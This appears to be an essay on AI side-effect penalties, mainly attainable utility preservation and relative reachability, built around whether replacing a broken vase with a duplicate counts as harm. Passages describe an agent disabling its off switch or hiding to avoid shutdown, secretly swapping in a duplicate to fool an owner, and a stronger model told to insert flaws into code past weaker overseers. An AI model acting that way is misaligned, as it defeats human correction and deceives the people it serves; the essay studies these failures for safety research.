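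None of these environments lets the agent repair or replace anything. In the original suite from Leike and colleagues, the agent can only move left, right, up and down, though their code later added the option of staying put. The vase breaks permanently when it reaches the end of the belt. The closest the agent can come to restoring anything is pushing the box back, but the episode ends when it reaches the goal, with the box still out of place. The experiments therefore show that relative reachability can discourage an agent from causing permanent losses, but they do not test whether it would discourage an agent from breaking a vase and putting out another.

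A newer version of the conveyor belt, MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, has the same limitation. Each state consists of the positions of the agent and the vase on a seven-by-seven grid, which gives 2,401 states. There is only one vase, so no state can represent a duplicate replacing the original.

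## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing goals that can no longer be achieved

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes a robot for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals, whereas relative reachability penalizes it for losing access to states.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward function, watch the agent make mistakes, and correct the function. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore remain able to do well on the reward function the designers will eventually settle on, which nobody can write down yet. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the robot preserve its ability to do well on a set of other reward functions, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to do well on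 the right one.

### The penalty and its scale

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent could collect, under a given reward function, by taking that action and then doing as well as possible. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, each with its own Q-values Qᵢ. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary functions, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

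For each function, the agent calculates the absolute difference between how well it could do after acting and how well it could do after waiting one step (the stepwise inaction baseline).

The raw sum depends on arbitrary units. If the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty grows tenfold, although the best way to pursue each goal stays the same. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total the agent could attain after waiting:

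SCALE(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary functions, of Qᵢ(s, noop)

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, and λ is a weight that loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks R might be. This scale works if all the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner introduced AUP, suggests using the impact of switching on a device that makes one paperclip as the unit.

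Dividing by the scale makes some penalties easy to predict. In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every attainable value to zero. The penalty before division then equalled the scale, so dividing gave 1, and an agent with a task reward of 1 received 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

### Why AUP penalizes gains

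Penalizing a robot for becoming more capable discourages it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so its attainable values are close to zero. If it hides in the factory, they are much higher. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this increase, but a penalty on the absolute difference would be large.

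Comparing a single step is not always enough. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though staying on forever is worth 250 when γ is 0.996. Simulating further steps of inaction, as relative reachability does for delayed effects, lets the agent compare a future in which it is still on with one in which it has shut down.

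### Relative reachability as a special case

AUP becomes relative reachability under three conditions:

- The designer uses one auxiliary function for each state, which rewards the agent for being in that state, and caps the values at 1 so that they behave like reachabilities.
- The penalty counts only decreases.
- The baseline is inaction from the beginning.

The third condition matches the version of relative reachability that Turner and colleagues tested.

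AUP takes less compute than relative reachability because it needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary function, and the designer can choose a small number of functions. The designer also becomes responsible for that choice, because an auxiliary function may or may not distinguish one vase from another, even though the formula does not mention objects.

### Turner's case against objects and world states

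Earlier in 2018, Turner had proposed whitelisting, which penalizes changes in an object's class. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he wrote that "impact isn't about object identities", nor about particle positions or a list of variables. By "identities" he seems to have meant what kind of thing an object is, as he had in his work on whitelisting. The statement therefore leaves open whether a duplicate vase is as good as the original.

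Turner also wanted an impact measure not to depend on how an agent represents the world. Two agents that describe the same world differently but do the same thing should calculate roughly the same impact. He judged that AUP met this requirement and that relative reachability did not, because relative reachability needs a sensible way to represent states and measure distances between them.

The 2018 version of AUP does not use states. Its auxiliary functions are all the computable utility functions over the agent's actions and observations, and the penalty considers only what happens after the agent's plan ends. This avoids choosing a state encoding, but what the agent can observe still limits which differences affect the penalty. If no later observation could distinguish the duplicate from the original vase, a completed exchange leaves every attainable value unchanged, so even an infinite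 set of goals would not protect the original.

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a post from 2019, discusses why some events feel like a big deal to people. Losing your keys, failing a critical exam or being locked in a room can matter enormously even though no object turns into something else. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would be a vast physical change, but it would matter to nobody. In another of Turner's examples, a $20,000 bonus would presumably feel just as important to somebody who has no idea what things are made of as it would to a physicist. He concluded that people judge impact by how much an event changes their ability to get what they want, and that they care about preserving objects because of what the objects mean to them.

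This is a good argument against measuring impact by counting physical changes. But it only moves the question of identity from the impact measure into people's utility functions, because some people want particular objects. The woman who inherited the vase from her grandmother wants to keep that vase, so anyone calculating what she can still attain has to decide whether the glued vase or a duplicate would satisfy her.

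A note to the post comes close to acknowledging this by saying that a description of the world is acceptable "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". The two-state encoding does that for somebody who only wants a place to put flowers, but it can't represent what the granddaughter cares about.

In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, one reader asked what an AI should preserve for somebody who believes in ghosts and cares whether they are happy. It could preserve the happiness that the person expects to bring about, or the happiness of real ghosts, which do not exist. The reader warned that preserving expectations leads to deceit. The same problem arises if the robot secretly puts out a duplicate of the grandmother's vase. The granddaughter still expects to keep the original, so a measure based on her expectations would register no loss. Turner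 agreed that "the formalisms aren't quite right enough to use as an explicit objective".

### The theory and the method

Turner distinguishes his theory of impact from the AUP method. According to the theory, an event is a big deal for someone if it changes what they can attain. AUP calculates an agent's penalty from the agent's own attainable utilities, as a proxy for people's. Turner explained in 2018 that working with humanity's attainable utilities would be "pretty complicated", and that the proxy led to more desirable behaviour anyway.

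Daniel Filan questioned the proxy on the podcast AXRP. He said that if a robot breaks his vase, the problem seems to be that he can no longer put it on his table, not that the robot has lost some ability. Turner replied that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. He added that the robot's attainable value does not always measure a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. But he did not know how to specify which actions are available to a human.

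The proxy can fail because the robot and its owner have different abilities. If the robot puts the vase on a high shelf that only it can reach, its own options hardly change, but the owner can no longer use the vase. *Be Considerate* (2021) addresses this by using the value functions of other agents, whose abilities may differ. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that AUP protects the agent's own options. The paper puts a constraint on harm to the recipient of the agent's care ahead of the agent's objective.

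The proxy can also fail when the owner has a goal that no auxiliary function represents. Under the theory, breaking the inherited vase has a large impact on the granddaughter, and a duplicate does not undo it. But the method may give the robot almost no penalty for breaking the vase if its auxiliary functions treat all vases alike. Basing the penalty on her attainable utilities would help only if the designer knew that she cared about the original.

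Another commenter on the 2019 post objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to apply the theory, and that it was unclear what the theory would add if designers could provide that understanding. Someone replied that a rough understanding might be enough, because slightly wrong auxiliary functions should do less harm than a slightly wrong goal. This seems plausible for an agent deciding whether to flood a factory. It is less reassuring when the agent has to preserve one particular vase among many, because the small error could be that the auxiliary functions don't distinguish that vase from the others.

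### The vase example

The calculation below applies AUP to the constructed vase example, again with γ = 0.99. It multiplies every value by 1 − γ, so that receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1.

One auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 whenever any vase is present. The robot can attain a value of 1 from the untouched room by waiting forever. It can attain 0.99 from the room with the broken vase by putting out a duplicate, which gives it nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step. A second function gives a reward of 1 only when the original vase is present, so the robot can never get any reward from it once the original is broken.

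| Auxiliary function | Value from untouched room | Value after breaking | Value after replacing | Change from breaking | Change after replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some vase is present | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The original is present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The designer can write the second function only in the three-state encoding. In the two-state encoding, no choice of functions would penalize breaking the vase heavily. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the states' attainable values differ by at most 1 − γᵏ on this scale, for any reward function between 0 and 1. Here k is 1, so the difference is at most 0.01. Replacing the vase returns the robot to the state it started in, so the difference is 0 for every function.

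The table compares each situation with the untouched room. AUP's stepwise baseline compares "replace" with waiting beside the broken vase. If the function rewards having some vase, replacing it raises the attainable value from 0.99 to 1, and AUP penalizes the robot slightly for this gain. If the function rewards having the original, the value is 0 either way and there is no penalty. (The Q-values in the formula begin one step earlier, which multiplies all these differences by 0.99.)

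Designers who don't want to choose the functions by hand can assign each state an independent random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the time it takes to reach a state stops mattering, and the attainable value approaches the highest reward among the states the robot can still reach. If it can still reach n states, the expected value of that highest reward is n/(n + 1).

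In the three-state encoding, the robot can reach three states from the untouched room and two after breaking the vase. The expected loss is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083. Replacing the vase does not reduce this loss, because the robot still cannot reach the state with the original vase. In the two-state encoding, the robot can reach both states before and after breaking the vase, so the expected loss is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

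The figure of 1/12 is an average over very different functions. The robot loses something only if the function gives the original the highest of the three rewards, which has a probability of 1/3, and the average loss is then 1/4. A single random function therefore misses the loss of the original two times out of three, and a set of five misses it about 13 percent of the time.

Random rewards also protect the original less as the description of the world becomes more detailed. Suppose the state also records whether each of ten lights is on, and the robot can switch them freely. There are now 3,072 states, and 2,048 remain reachable after the vase breaks. The expected loss falls to about 0.00016, because at least one of the remaining states almost certainly has a reward close to the highest. Undiscounted relative reachability would still give a penalty of 1/3, since the robot can no longer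 reach a third of the states.

### The gridworld tests of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent had to avoid one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent usually received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from a score the agent could not see.

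Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 30 of these functions by default. One agent learned its behaviour by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. Most of the others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome at suitable settings.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on the belt | Pallet |
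|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and ignored gains. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences. The results therefore favour those two design choices but do not show that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states.

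In the crate world, five random functions were enough to discourage the side effect. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of functions before one happened to do this. Turner and colleagues took the result as evidence that the values tend to rise and fall together. Turner said on AXRP that at the time he could explain this only informally. For example, an agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals, and one that gets faster can achieve many of them sooner.

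Unlike whitelisting, AUP penalizes moving a crate into a corner. The crate's class has not changed, so whitelisting applies no penalty, but the agent can no longer do anything that requires the crate to be elsewhere. As in the tests of relative reachability, the agent cannot repair or replace anything, so none of the five worlds tests whether it would let the original object be lost as long as it kept its abilities.

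### Rewarding future tasks

The future-task method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) starts from a similar idea but rewards the agent for being able to complete a later task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The value of a task is the reachability of its goal from the agent's current state. The agent receives the average of these values, multiplied by a weight for the importance of future tasks. It receives the full amount when its current task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step.

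On its own, this reward encourages interference, as in the sushi example, because the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking a person's food away. The paper therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. Both agents then pursue the same goal, and the real agent receives its reward only when both have reached it. The value of the task becomes the expected value of γ raised to the larger of their two step counts. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, because the person would have eaten the food, the real agent gains nothing by keeping that goal reachable.

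In the three-state vase example, the reference agent stands in the untouched room. Before the vase breaks, the average value of the three tasks is (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801)/3, or about 0.990. Afterwards, the value of reaching the original falls to 0 and the other two values stay the same, so the average falls to about 0.657. The difference is 1/3, the same as the relative reachability penalty. The agent gains nothing by reaching the duplicate sooner, because it has to wait for the reference agent. AUP, by contrast, would count the improved access to the duplicate as a change.

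The paper argues that simple goals can stand in for more complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can later do a task that needs both. Simple goals don't help preserve an original object if the encoding represents it and its duplicate as the same, because no goal state then requires the original.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead, and its neighbours determine what happens to it next. The agent earns reward by creating patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are often fragile and in the way.

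The side-effect score compares the world after the agent has acted with the world as it would have been without the agent. For each kind of cell, 1,000 successive states from each history are used to calculate how often that kind occupies each square. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell a short way adds little to the distance, while creating or destroying one adds a full unit. The benchmark reports the score for green cells.

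The score therefore compares the kinds of cells in particular places and does not track individual cells. If a green pattern dies and an identical one grows in the same place, the final comparison shows no difference. Colour is a partial record of history, because new cells inherit the majority colour of their parents and the agent's own cells can have a different colour. The score would count a replacement in the agent's colour as a change, but not one that grew from green neighbours.

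This is a reasonable choice for the Game of Life. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever, and at every step two cells die and two others come to life. People watching it see one pattern that persists. Wainwright and Eckersley also designed levels in which a safe agent should prefer to disturb yellow patterns, which regenerate, rather than fragile ones. A good score in SafeLife is evidence that an agent preserves patterns, but not that it preserves the original objects.

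*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary function. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward, although it wasn't chosen to represent green cells.

AUP's side-effect score was 27.8 percent of an ordinary agent's in the easiest building task and 63 percent in a version with more green cells, where AUP also earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, AUP eliminated only about a quarter of the side effects. Its best reward was 111 percent of the ordinary agent's, with 39 percent of the side effects, in a building task with random sources of new cells.

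A simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, avoided side effects at least as well as AUP in the three tasks without random sources. But it reduced the agent's reward, and in the fourth task the agent usually earned nothing. AUP was therefore most useful where much of the world was changing anyway. The paper has no explanation for why AUP performed poorly with more than two auxiliary functions, even though extra functions had helped in the small grid worlds.

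### AUP in 2025 and 2026

By 2021, Turner was less hopeful about using impact penalties to control very capable AI. He told the AXRP podcast that even if designers could reliably limit an AI's impact, competition would push companies to set the limit too high. Two recent proposals keep the form of the AUP penalty but change what it measures.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP the fourth of five ranked objectives for an agent that should accept correction. The first three are deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch and telling the truth, and the last is doing the task. Because the agent may not know the state of the world, the penalty compares the expected value of each auxiliary function under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts.

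In the basic version, these functions score the state rather than the most the agent could attain from it. A function for "some vase is present" would therefore fall from 1 to 0 when the vase breaks, even if the robot could put out a duplicate one step later. Breaking the vase thus incurs a much larger penalty than in the original AUP, but a duplicate would still bring the score back to 1. The paper's results are proofs. Nayebi lists extending AUP signals to agents that use tools for hours as an open problem.

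*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, identifies three limitations of the original AUP: it requires Q-values for every auxiliary function, provides no principled way to set λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper replaces the Q-values with scores from any collection of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for the proposed action and its score for a cautious alternative.

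The method adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. If the cautious alternative is always harmless and every other action receives some penalty, the average loss eventually settles at or below α.

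In a test with 300 programming tasks, a stronger model wrote code, sometimes under instructions to insert a flaw, and weaker models reviewed it. With a target of 5 percent, the system accepted flawed code in 5.0 percent of cases and solved 14.3 percent of the tasks. Always choosing the cautious alternative solved 12.0 percent. With no oversight, the system solved 29.0 percent but accepted flawed code in 55.0 percent of cases.

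These overseers could be told to treat an original and its duplicate differently, while a fixed set of random functions may never distinguish them. But the penalty no longer measures what anybody can attain, so it need not be larger for permanent damage than for easily reversed damage. The guarantee also applies to an average over many actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* warns that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and the same limitation applies to unique objects. A robot could break the inherited vase on its first day, become more cautious, and still meet its target for the year.

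## When two states count as the same

Neither relative reachability nor AUP mentions the vase, but both work from a description of the world that somebody has to supply. In the vase example, the penalty for breaking the original depended heavily on whether the description gave the duplicate a state of its own. The example is tiny, so one might hope that a better description would remove the problem. The following argument concludes that it would not:

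1. A measure computed from states registers only the differences that the state encoding records.
2. If the original and the duplicate share a state, or if the agent would observe the same things with either vase whatever it did, exchanging one for the other costs exactly nothing.
3. If the encoding records every difference, every action is irreversible.
4. Any encoding in between depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

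If these premises are true, a designer who uses an impact measure still has to decide when a vase counts as the same vase. The designer makes that decision earlier, when choosing the encoding, where it is easier to overlook.

That a measure registers only recorded differences follows from the definitions, because both formulas take states as inputs. The other premises need more defence.

### Why an exchange can cost nothing

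Suppose the robot exchanges the original for a duplicate in one step and leaves everything else as it would have been if the robot had waited. If the encoding gives both vases the same label, the room with the duplicate and the baseline room are in the same state, x. Under relative reachability, the loss for each state s is

max(R(x; s) − R(x; s), 0) = 0

so the average loss is 0 too. Under AUP, the change for each auxiliary reward function r is

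|V_r(x) − V_r(x)| = 0

where V_r(x) is the most the robot could obtain from x under r. Changing the discount factor, weighting some states more heavily or adding auxiliary functions makes no difference, provided that the functions reward states and not the act of exchanging vases. Simulating the future doesn't help either. By the Markov property, two situations with the same label have the same chances of leading to every later label, so the two simulated futures match at every step.

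The same holds for the 2018 version of AUP, which uses actions and observations instead of states. Let h be a possible sequence of future actions and observations, and let U(h) be its value under some utility function. Suppose that, whatever policy π the robot follows, each sequence is equally likely with either vase:

P(h | π, original) = P(h | π, duplicate)

The expected value of U under π is then the same with either vase. This holds for every policy, so it holds for the best one:

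max over π of E[U | π, original] = max over π of E[U | π, duplicate]

The attainable value therefore stays the same for every U. Relative reachability gives the same result if its targets are things the robot could observe, because each policy reaches each target just as surely and quickly with either vase.

The penalty can be zero even if the robot knows what it has done. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent uses its full history to make predictions, but the utility functions score only what happens after its plan ends. A robot could remember putting the original in the cupboard where the duplicate used to be, and every attainable value could still be unchanged. Confessing to the owner would not produce a different observation, because she would react the same way to a false confession.

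The condition is strict. If the original had a chip in its base that the owner could look for, some policy would reveal the exchange, and the penalty could be positive for a function that depended on the chip. Most real replacements differ from the original in some detectable way like this. The proof applies to perfect duplicates and to replacements that neither the robot's sensors nor the people around it can distinguish from the original.

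Bisimulation is a formal test of whether two states behave alike. Computer scientists use it to shrink large problems by merging equivalent states. Two states pass if each action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) describes ways to compute distances between states based on this idea.

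In the three-state vase encoding, whether the original and the duplicate count as the same state depends entirely on the reward. If the reward is for having any vase, they pass the test, because in either state waiting keeps a vase on the table, breaking it leaves a broken one, and the rewards match throughout. Merging them gives the two-state encoding. If the reward is for having the original, they fail the test and the encoding keeps three states. The room's physical behavior is the same in both cases, so it can't determine how many states there should be.

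### When every difference counts

The obvious response is to record more. At the extreme, a state could be the whole history of the episode so far, including each of the robot's actions. Suppose that an episode has a maximum length and that only finitely many things can happen at each step, so that the number of histories is finite. Relative reachability then treats all departures from the baseline alike, as the following proof shows:

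1. A history can only grow. From a history h, the robot can reach another history only if that history begins with h.
2. Let b be the baseline history and x the actual one, with the same length but at least one difference. No history begins with both b and x, so no history that is reachable from b is also reachable from x.
3. For every history s that is reachable from b, R(x; s) is 0, and the loss is R(b; s). For every other history, R(b; s) is 0, and so is the loss.
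4. The penalty is therefore d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all histories s, of R(b; s).

The actual history x does not appear in the result, so every departure at a given step gets the same penalty, which is the largest possible with that baseline.

In the vase example, an episode of up to two steps has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 possible histories. After the first step, the baseline history is "wait", from which the robot can reach that same history and three longer ones. The penalty for any other first action is therefore (1 + 3 × 0.99)/13, or about 0.305. The robot gets the same penalty for breaking the vase as for trying to replace an intact vase, even though the second action changes nothing in the room.

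If the state records everything, the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the robot for every action other than waiting. Going around a vase takes more actions than walking through it, so the robot would have an extra reason to break the vase. If the baseline is instead inaction from the beginning, the robot can never return to the baseline history after its first action. Its later penalties are the same whatever it does, so it has no further reason to be careful. Relative reachability then has the defect that Krakovna and colleagues designed it to correct in the simpler unreachability penalty.

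AUP has a similar problem if each history gets its own random reward. The robot's attainable value before and after a departure depends on two separate sets of histories with unrelated rewards. In the vase example, these sets have the same size and structure whichever action the robot takes, so breaking the vase and pointlessly trying to replace it have the same expected penalty. Turner expected his unlimited set of utility functions to create a background penalty of this sort, equal for every action except waiting, and relied on dividing by the impact of making one paperclip to compensate for it.

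Defining states by a very detailed physical description comes close to using whole histories as states, which no sensible designer would do. A robot that crosses a room stirs and slightly warms the air, and it has no practical way to put every molecule back. Daniel Filan and Krakovna have both worried about air molecules for this reason. Krakovna ranked irrelevant details first among her concerns about impact measures. She expected heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules to dominate a value-agnostic measure in the real world, and she expected random auxiliary functions to mostly reward particular arrangements of the air. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would have less of this problem, because it would treat many different arrangements of them as one state.

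Arbital's *Low impact* points out that if all of an agent's actions already get the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one it chooses. For example, almost anything an agent does will eventually move the air around the world, so an agent that is going to disturb the weather anyway gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. Arbital adds that the problem might not appear in training. An AI with a simple model of the world could believe that most of its actions leave most things untouched, and behave carefully. If it later learned that every action has some tiny effect on everything, the same penalty would stop influencing its choices.

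Lowering the weight on the penalty doesn't help the agent distinguish serious changes from trivial ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent in a chaotic environment will do nothing unless the weight is small enough to let it act, in which case it may cause the damage that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

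Armstrong and Levinstein recommend avoiding overly fine-grained descriptions. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can use broad totals instead of modeling each customer. This is sensible advice, but Lindner and colleagues see two problems with relying on it. Chaotic effects can also appear in coarse descriptions, since even a rough description may include the weather. And a capable agent may improve its predictions by changing its own description of the world, in which case the designer no longer controls how detailed it is. Whitelisting had a similar weakness, since a floor lost its protection once the agent began to represent it as separate tiles.

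### The bucket of water

An encoding should therefore record some differences between states and ignore others. Stuart Armstrong's bucket of water is a good test of whether anyone can choose which differences to record without knowing what people care about.

A robot has to reach a destination, and its fastest route is through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge of the pool, directly in the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If the robot runs straight through, it will kick the bucket in. Armstrong asks whether this action is reversible, and the answer depends on the description:

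| What the encoding records | Can the robot undo the kick? | When this would be a suitable encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Rough quantity of water | Yes, by refilling the bucket from the pool | It is just a bucket of water |
| Balance of salts | Yes, but with a lot of difficult work | Somebody prepared the water for an industrial process |
| Exact molecules | No | The water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died |

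The robot's movements are the same in all three cases. Armstrong argues that nearly every action causes a large and irreversible loss under some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and there is something to gain, rather than always going around it to be safe.

Armstrong concluded that a measure of low impact needs some information about human preferences, because only preferences determine whether kicking the bucket is forbidden, permitted or required. It doesn't need all of that information, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. Krakovna replied that impact measures do not have to be value-agnostic, as long as they need less information about preferences than a system that learns human values in general. Armstrong said that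 in that case they fully agreed.

The case is even harder than the table suggests, because recording exact molecules wouldn't really suit the widow either. A little of the water evaporates every hour, and an encoding that distinguished every molecule would treat this as a permanent loss of the original state, just like the kick. She presumably thinks the water is still her husband's bathwater after some of it evaporates, but wouldn't be if someone tipped it out and refilled the bucket from a tap. An encoding that respected this would need a rule for how much of the water could change before it stopped being the same water. Philosophers ask the same question about the planks of the ship of Theseus.

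A commenter on Armstrong's example observed that a seemingly neutral choice of how to describe the world makes some preferences impossible to express. If the system does not track salt levels, nobody can ask it to preserve them. Arbital similarly calls the question of which variables an agent should leave alone "value-laden", meaning that answering it reliably requires knowing a lot about human goals.

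Human descriptions of the world also seem to depend on purposes. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, suggested that people group situations together when the same kinds of action would get them something they want. A pile of money fifty steps to the left and one fifty steps to the right both count as "within reach". Money on the moon and money near another star both count as "out of reach", so moving it from the moon to the other star seems unimportant, although it is a huge physical change.

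Sotala's historical example is the law of land ownership. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. The lack of a limit mattered little until aeroplanes flew over people's property. Congress then had to decide, and it made the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946.

The ordinary concept of "the same vase" may be similarly incomplete. Few owners have had to say whether they would accept a perfect duplicate, because nobody could make one. A designer choosing between the two-state and three-state encodings has to decide for them and cannot simply look up what they meant.

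### Protecting power instead of details

Turner did not think AUP had to answer Armstrong's question. He replied that kicking the bucket would change many attainable values, so an agent that looked far enough ahead would walk around it. More importantly, he thought tracking salts and molecules missed the purpose of AUP, which was to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want. He expected random goals to be enough for this because an agent that gains resources or control becomes better at pursuing almost any goal.

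He used a variant of his unreachable stars example to argue that AUP differs fundamentally from relative reachability. If somebody rotated a vast shell of the universe that nobody can ever visit, relative reachability would, by his account, assign this the maximum impact, because no earlier state would remain reachable. Rotating the shell would barely change a person's attainable utility, whereas ruining the Earth would change it a great deal.

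The same worry arises in a smaller example, where an encoding records only whether a wall is white or yellow and whether a vase is intact or broken. Suppose the robot can't undo painting the wall or breaking the vase. Either action makes two of the four states unreachable, so undiscounted relative reachability gives each a penalty of 1/2, even if the paint is a small mark behind a wardrobe.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that relative reachability could avoid this if the designer described the world using only selected features. If the encoding left out the wall's colour, painting the wall would carry no penalty. This works, but somebody has to decide that the colour doesn't matter, and the argument is that this judgement is unavoidable.

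Krakovna thought Turner's reply did not address the main point of Armstrong's objection. If designers use information about preferences to choose the auxiliary functions, then AUP is consistent with what Armstrong said. If they don't, they cannot be sure that the agent's description distinguishes a treasured bucket of water from an ordinary one, and AUP may give the same penalty for kicking either one. Turner called this a cogent summary, but thought there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needed to achieve.

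Turner's reply is good if the aim is to prevent an AI from seizing control, since refilling a bucket with the wrong water doesn't help a robot gain control. It is much less convincing if the aim is to preserve a particular object. The widow has lost the bathwater, even though she has as much power as before and can still correct or switch off the robot.

A commenter offered a more ambitious defence, and thought that AUP could distinguish valuable water from ordinary water without information about preferences. Under most utility functions, a refilled bucket with the right salts is about as good as the first one. Spilling the water therefore reduces attainable value by roughly the value of the time and materials needed to replace it, so a mixture gets more protection if it is harder to recreate. The commenter was unsure whether AUP really works this way, but it is a plausible account of the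 industrial bucket. The penalty would be smallest for the widow's bucket, where the loss matters most, because ordinary bathwater is easy to replace.

### Options that survive when states do not

Krakovna has suggested that people often want to keep an option, such as the option of having vases. That option can remain even if the world never returns to exactly the same state. After the robot stirs the air, the room can't return to its exact earlier arrangement, but many of the arrangements it can still reach include a vase.

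Relative reachability can represent an option like this as a set of target states, which the robot reaches by entering any state in the set. In the three-state vase example, the option of having a vase is the set containing "original" and "duplicate". A robot in the room with the duplicate has already reached this set, so the set's reachability is 1 and the exchange causes no loss. If the designer also includes the set containing only "original", the exchange lowers that set's reachability from 1 to 0.

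Using sets is an improvement because the encoding can contain a lot of detail without every detail generating a penalty. This resolves the worry about air molecules if the designer chooses sensible sets. But the result now depends on the choice of sets, as it previously depended on the choice of states. If the designer includes only the set of all rooms with a vase, the result for the duplicate is the same as with the two-state encoding.

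Krakovna worked out when an impact measure could be independent of how an agent describes the world. She started from a hierarchy in which physical arrangements determine observations, and an encoding groups observations into states. She called an encoding consistent with the true reward function if it never puts two arrangements with different true rewards in the same state. Without this restriction, an encoding with only one state would be allowed, and everything would have zero impact under it.

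The coarsest consistent encoding distinguishes only what the true reward requires. If the true reward depends on having a vase but not on its colour, this encoding has the same state for a green vase and a blue one. A more detailed encoding can record the colour without changing the measure if it still uses a reward for having a vase of either colour. If it gives each of the new states its own random reward, some of the reward functions will favour green over blue, and the penalty will change. Krakovna concluded that AUP and the version of relative reachability with sets are independent of the encoding only if the designer defines them using the coarsest consistent one.

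This limits the claim in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that AUP is "value-agnostic" and "representation-agnostic". According to Krakovna's analysis, finding the coarsest consistent encoding requires knowing which differences the true reward depends on. The granddaughter and the owner who only wants somewhere to put flowers would therefore need different encodings.

### Descriptions borrowed from physics

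Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's bucket tried to choose the encoding without referring to preferences. Physicists routinely describe a system with a few large-scale quantities, and some quantities are much better than others for predicting what the system will do. If someone shakes a box of sand, the total mass and the speed of shaking help a good deal in predicting what will happen next, but a number computed by scrambling the digits of one atom's position is almost useless a moment later. In a solar system, the positions of the few massive bodies allow good predictions for a long time, while the speeds of random specks of dust do not.

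The proposal is to consider only the quantities that are good for prediction. The robot has an hour to act and another hour in which it could undo its action. The action is reversible if the robot could use the second hour, whether or not it does, to bring all those quantities close to what they would have been if it had done nothing.

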